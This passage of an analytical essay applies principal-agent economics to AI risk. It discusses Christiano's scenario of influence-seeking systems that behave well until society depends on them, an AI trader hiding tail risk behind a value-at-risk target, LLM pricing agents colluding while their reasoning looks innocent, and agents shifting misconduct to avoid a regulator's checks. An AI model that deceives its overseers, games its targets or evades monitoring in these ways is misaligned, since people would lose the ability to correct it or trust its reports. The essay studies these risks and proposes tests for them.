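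In the second part of Christiano's story, training produces some systems that seek influence. They do well in training because doing so helps them gain influence. They might keep behaving well until people depended on them so heavily that society could not recover if many failed together, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. In the comments, he said he thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

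Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that economists have studied this kind of problem at length. In their terms, a *principal* pays an *agent* to do something but can't see everything the agent does.

Suppose an owner hires a manager to run a project. It succeeds 80% of the time if the manager works hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't, and he would want $10,000 to make the effort. An owner who could watch him would pay $10,000. An owner who sees only whether the project succeeds, and can't fine him if it fails, has to offer a $25,000 bonus for success. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, and 40% of $25,000 is $10,000. He then earns $20,000 on average. Economists call the extra $10,000 an *agency rent*.

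In this example, the owner is better off with a more capable manager. If that manager needs only $5,000 to make the effort worthwhile, the bonus falls to $12,500 and the rent to $5,000. But the owner is worse off if it is harder to tell whether the manager worked. If the project succeeds 60% of the time even without hard work, the original manager's bonus rises to $50,000 and his rent to $30,000.

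Hanson finds roughly this pattern in the research. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as possible, yet they still tend to find modest rents. Agents cause more trouble when they can hide what they know and do, when results are noisy, when they are hard to replace, and when they coordinate easily. Hanson thinks that people who expect AI to be radically different have the burden of arguing for it. He doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do worse with cleverer advisers.

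Edward V of England really was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, an able soldier and administrator who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and Edward disappeared. A weaker protector might have lost the throne to somebody else, so this doesn't show that a child king is better off with one. But the manager in the example could only work or slack off, while Richard could also take the throne.

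Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that principal-agent research is not much evidence for or against Christiano's story. Hanson had taken Christiano to be predicting enormous agency rents, but Christiano told them he wasn't. He expects ordinary rents to make AI systems rich as a group over time. People could then lose out in a conflict with them, or have a smaller share of influence over the future even without one. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to conflict. Principal-agent research covers how much an agent can earn, but not what the agent does with the money.

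Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson discussed an example with the economist Daniel Garrett, in which someone rewards an AI for reducing carbon dioxide without realising that one way to do it would kill everyone. Garrett said economists may give such cases little attention because the conclusion is so immediate, and that economists' research does not show that they can't happen. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most of the research also assumes that courts can enforce the contract, which they may not be able to do with a very powerful AI.

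Some of what they report supports Hanson. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition between them might keep rents low, though competition would protect an owner less if every copy had the same hidden fault. They also cite the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that people have relied increasingly on measurable targets since the Industrial Revolution, and pursued them harder, while life has kept improving. This is probably the best use of the market record in the debate. Christiano could accept it, though, because he expects the worst trouble only once people can no longer understand the systems well enough to correct the targets.

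Hanson's evidence is reassuring about clever agents but not about opaque ones. Carlier and Davidson quote a study that found that rents grow as a task becomes more complex and opaque, because the agent's actions are harder to monitor. This research gives a reason to worry if people get worse at checking AI systems' work, even if the systems' improvement at that work is harmless.

### When only one side can read the other

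Brunnermeier thinks an AI agent might base its decisions on categories that nobody can translate into human terms, a problem employers don't usually have with managers. Two bond traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise interest rates, but they agree on what a rise would be. One may know something the other doesn't, but she could explain it if she wanted to.

He calls understanding *asymmetric* for a class of questions when one party understands how the other will respond to the relevant situations, but the other's best available model of the first is systematically wrong.

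His example comes from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. Professional commentators at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and the asymmetry disappeared once the commentators worked out the reason for the move.

The example fits one half of the definition better than the other. The commentators misread AlphaGo, but AlphaGo didn't need to understand them or Lee, only Go. Two games later, it misjudged Lee's 78th move and lost. A program that could predict what people would do in many situations would be a better example. Language models may come closer, since they learn from a vast amount of what people have written about themselves.

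Asymmetric understanding requires that nobody can explain how one party decides, because a usable explanation would end the misreading. But the lack of an explanation is not enough. A program that trades erratically may baffle everyone without understanding anything itself, and if two AI traders can't predict each other, neither has the advantage. People may also have a rough rule that works without an explanation, as doctors did with aspirin.

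Rough rules work for aspirin because the drug does not respond to them, but a strategic agent might adapt to them. Banks often limit risk using *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 99% of days. Suppose an AI trading program has to earn as much as it can while keeping this figure at zero. It could find a bet that earns $100,000 on 99.5% of days and loses $30 million on the others. The bet loses about $50,000 a day on average, but its value at risk is zero, and it has a 74% chance of going 60 trading days without a loss (0.995^60 ≈ 0.74). Brunnermeier points out that a program can take on hidden risks like this just by pursuing the target it was given, without intending to deceive anyone.

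Human traders can make the same bet, and a bank could detect it by checking what happens on the worst 1% of days. The example therefore shows why a fixed rule can fail, but it would be a case of asymmetric understanding only if the bank could not recognise the danger even after a careful look. Brunnermeier fears that AI agents will find strategies that central banks will understand only after the damage is done.

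### Prices that are harder to interpret

Traders and central banks try to work out from prices what other people know. If shares in a tin mine jump, a trader may guess that somebody has good news about the ore. This guess relies on a rough idea of how people with good news behave. Brunnermeier argues that such guesses become unreliable when AI agents do much of the trading for reasons nobody can interpret. Human traders who can't tell why a price has fallen may be reluctant to buy, even though such buying often helps to stop a fall. Traders without good AI may leave the market.

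The can manufacturer in Hayek's example would be less affected, since he never needed to know why tin had become more expensive. But he does need the increase to reflect a real shortage. If AI agents reacting to one another push the price up by 20% for a month, he may switch to a worse material even though tin is no scarcer.

Brunnermeier proposes two separate markets, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast orders that come mostly from AI. If the AI market broke down, people could still trade in the other, and they would have kept the skills to do so. He compares this to the watertight compartments of a ship. Both markets would work less well on ordinary days, because each would have fewer buyers and sellers.

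He doubts that pauses and off switches would be enough without such a fallback. AI agents could learn to trigger a pause to shut out their rivals. Switching off all the agents could itself cause a panic if they were making most of the offers to buy and sell.

Keeping the two markets separate would be hard, however. If a share costs $30 in one and $31 in the other, anyone with access to both can buy in the first and sell in the second until the prices meet. The same trades would spread a crash from one market to the other. Regulators could ban these trades in an emergency, but they would have to recognise the emergency in time. They would also struggle to stop people in the slow market from entering whatever trades an AI recommends.

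Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and the scenario a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but severe one. He thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

### An economy that doesn't need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that markets have served people fairly well partly because they depend on human labour, which has little to do with whether anyone understands them. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she usually has money because somebody wants her work. People influence economies and governments deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but these systems also have to look after people to some extent because they need workers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour.

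If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff will tend to lose to companies that replace them. Governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would then have less reason to educate or represent their citizens. This could happen without any AI trying to take power. In a milder version, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a more severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

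Opacity supports this argument but isn't essential to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and in ways too complex, for people to oversee it. But people could understand what was happening and still lose their jobs and influence. The argument also gives another reason not to rely on the market record. If markets worked well for people partly because they depended on people, their record may not be a good guide even to future markets.

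Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, asks when humans were ever in control. It also argues that AIs in China and America are unlikely to collude against people, and that many owners and many AIs will probably keep one another in check. The question about control is fair, but the point about collusion misses most of the argument, because companies that replace their staff with AI to undercut one another don't have to agree on anything.

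*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the stronger objection that people would still own the capital. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to owners, and AI then triples production and does all the work. If AI systems earn no wages, the owners get the whole $300. People are richer as a group, but those who lived on wages get nothing unless the owners share their income or the government taxes and redistributes it. The post concludes that a few people holding nearly all the power is more likely than everyone losing it. It argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies probably wouldn't let themselves be pushed aside if truthful AI advisers could warn them. This is a good argument against total disempowerment, but it doesn't show that anyone outside that small group would keep power.

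The post also suggests that people could deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that every feedback loop in such stories makes things worse, even though people who feel threatened also organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Nobody has measured which force would be stronger.

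### Markets of AI agents

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a market experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962, with language models as the traders. Each of 11 buyers has a private maximum price and each of 11 sellers a private minimum, ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. They post offers over five rounds, and each can trade once per round. In theory, the market should settle at six trades a round at a price of $2, although none of the traders knows this. Smith's human traders came close to this. Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models.

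| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Typical distance from $2, round 1 to round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% to 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 67% |

The smallest model did best, while agents using the full GPT-5.4 often improved their offers a cent at a time and never reached a deal. Newer models may do better, and the human figures come from a single session. Still, the experiment suggests that the rules of Hayek's market may not work as well unless traders behave roughly like people.

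*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes GPT-4 agents that quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered the prices. In another study it covers, the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices too high, so reading the reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), AI sellers instead undercut one another until they were selling below cost. Struski and colleagues add that high prices are not clear evidence of collusion, because their agents missed the competitive price anyway.

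It is hard to predict how a market will behave just from knowing that AI agents trade in it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) focuses on risks that arise from interaction and that nobody could deduce by studying each agent separately. In one of its scenarios, trading agents in an electricity grid follow one another and make prices unstable. The researchers constructed these scenarios to illustrate what could happen, and the scenarios don't show how likely it is.

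In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their real belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs of the market, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

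The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice, and rated their deals about as fair as the others rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If preferences were random, a split at least this favourable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time. In this small case, participants lost money because they couldn't judge their own agents, though an inspector with all the records could easily see the loss.

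### What would settle the comparison

Anthropic ran the same market four times at once, which would be impossible with human traders, who can't be copied. Markets of AI agents may therefore be easier to study than human ones. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that, so far, most of the evidence comes from simulations and few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market.

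Researchers could run one market with people, another with copies of a single model and a third with a mixture of models, then cause a shortage or spread a false rumour halfway through each. If the copies failed together much more often than the people did, the record of human markets would be a poor guide to AI ones. If the mixture did as well as the people, the problem would be too little variety, not opacity. In some runs, they could also announce that a regulator was checking all trades above a certain size, and see whether the agents shifted their bad behaviour to smaller trades.

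Researchers could test for asymmetric understanding by having people and AI agents predict each other's choices in 100 new situations. If the agents were right 80% of the time and the people only 50%, on questions of similar difficulty, that would be a real gap. It would be much less worrying if an hour of explanation closed it, as explanation did for AlphaGo's move 37, than if it remained after experts had studied the agents for months.

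Gradual disempowerment is harder to test, because no country has an economy that runs without human labour. The closest cases may be governments that get most of their revenue from oil and depend less on taxing their citizens' work. If they served their citizens worse than similar governments without oil, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Researchers would also have to explain Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.
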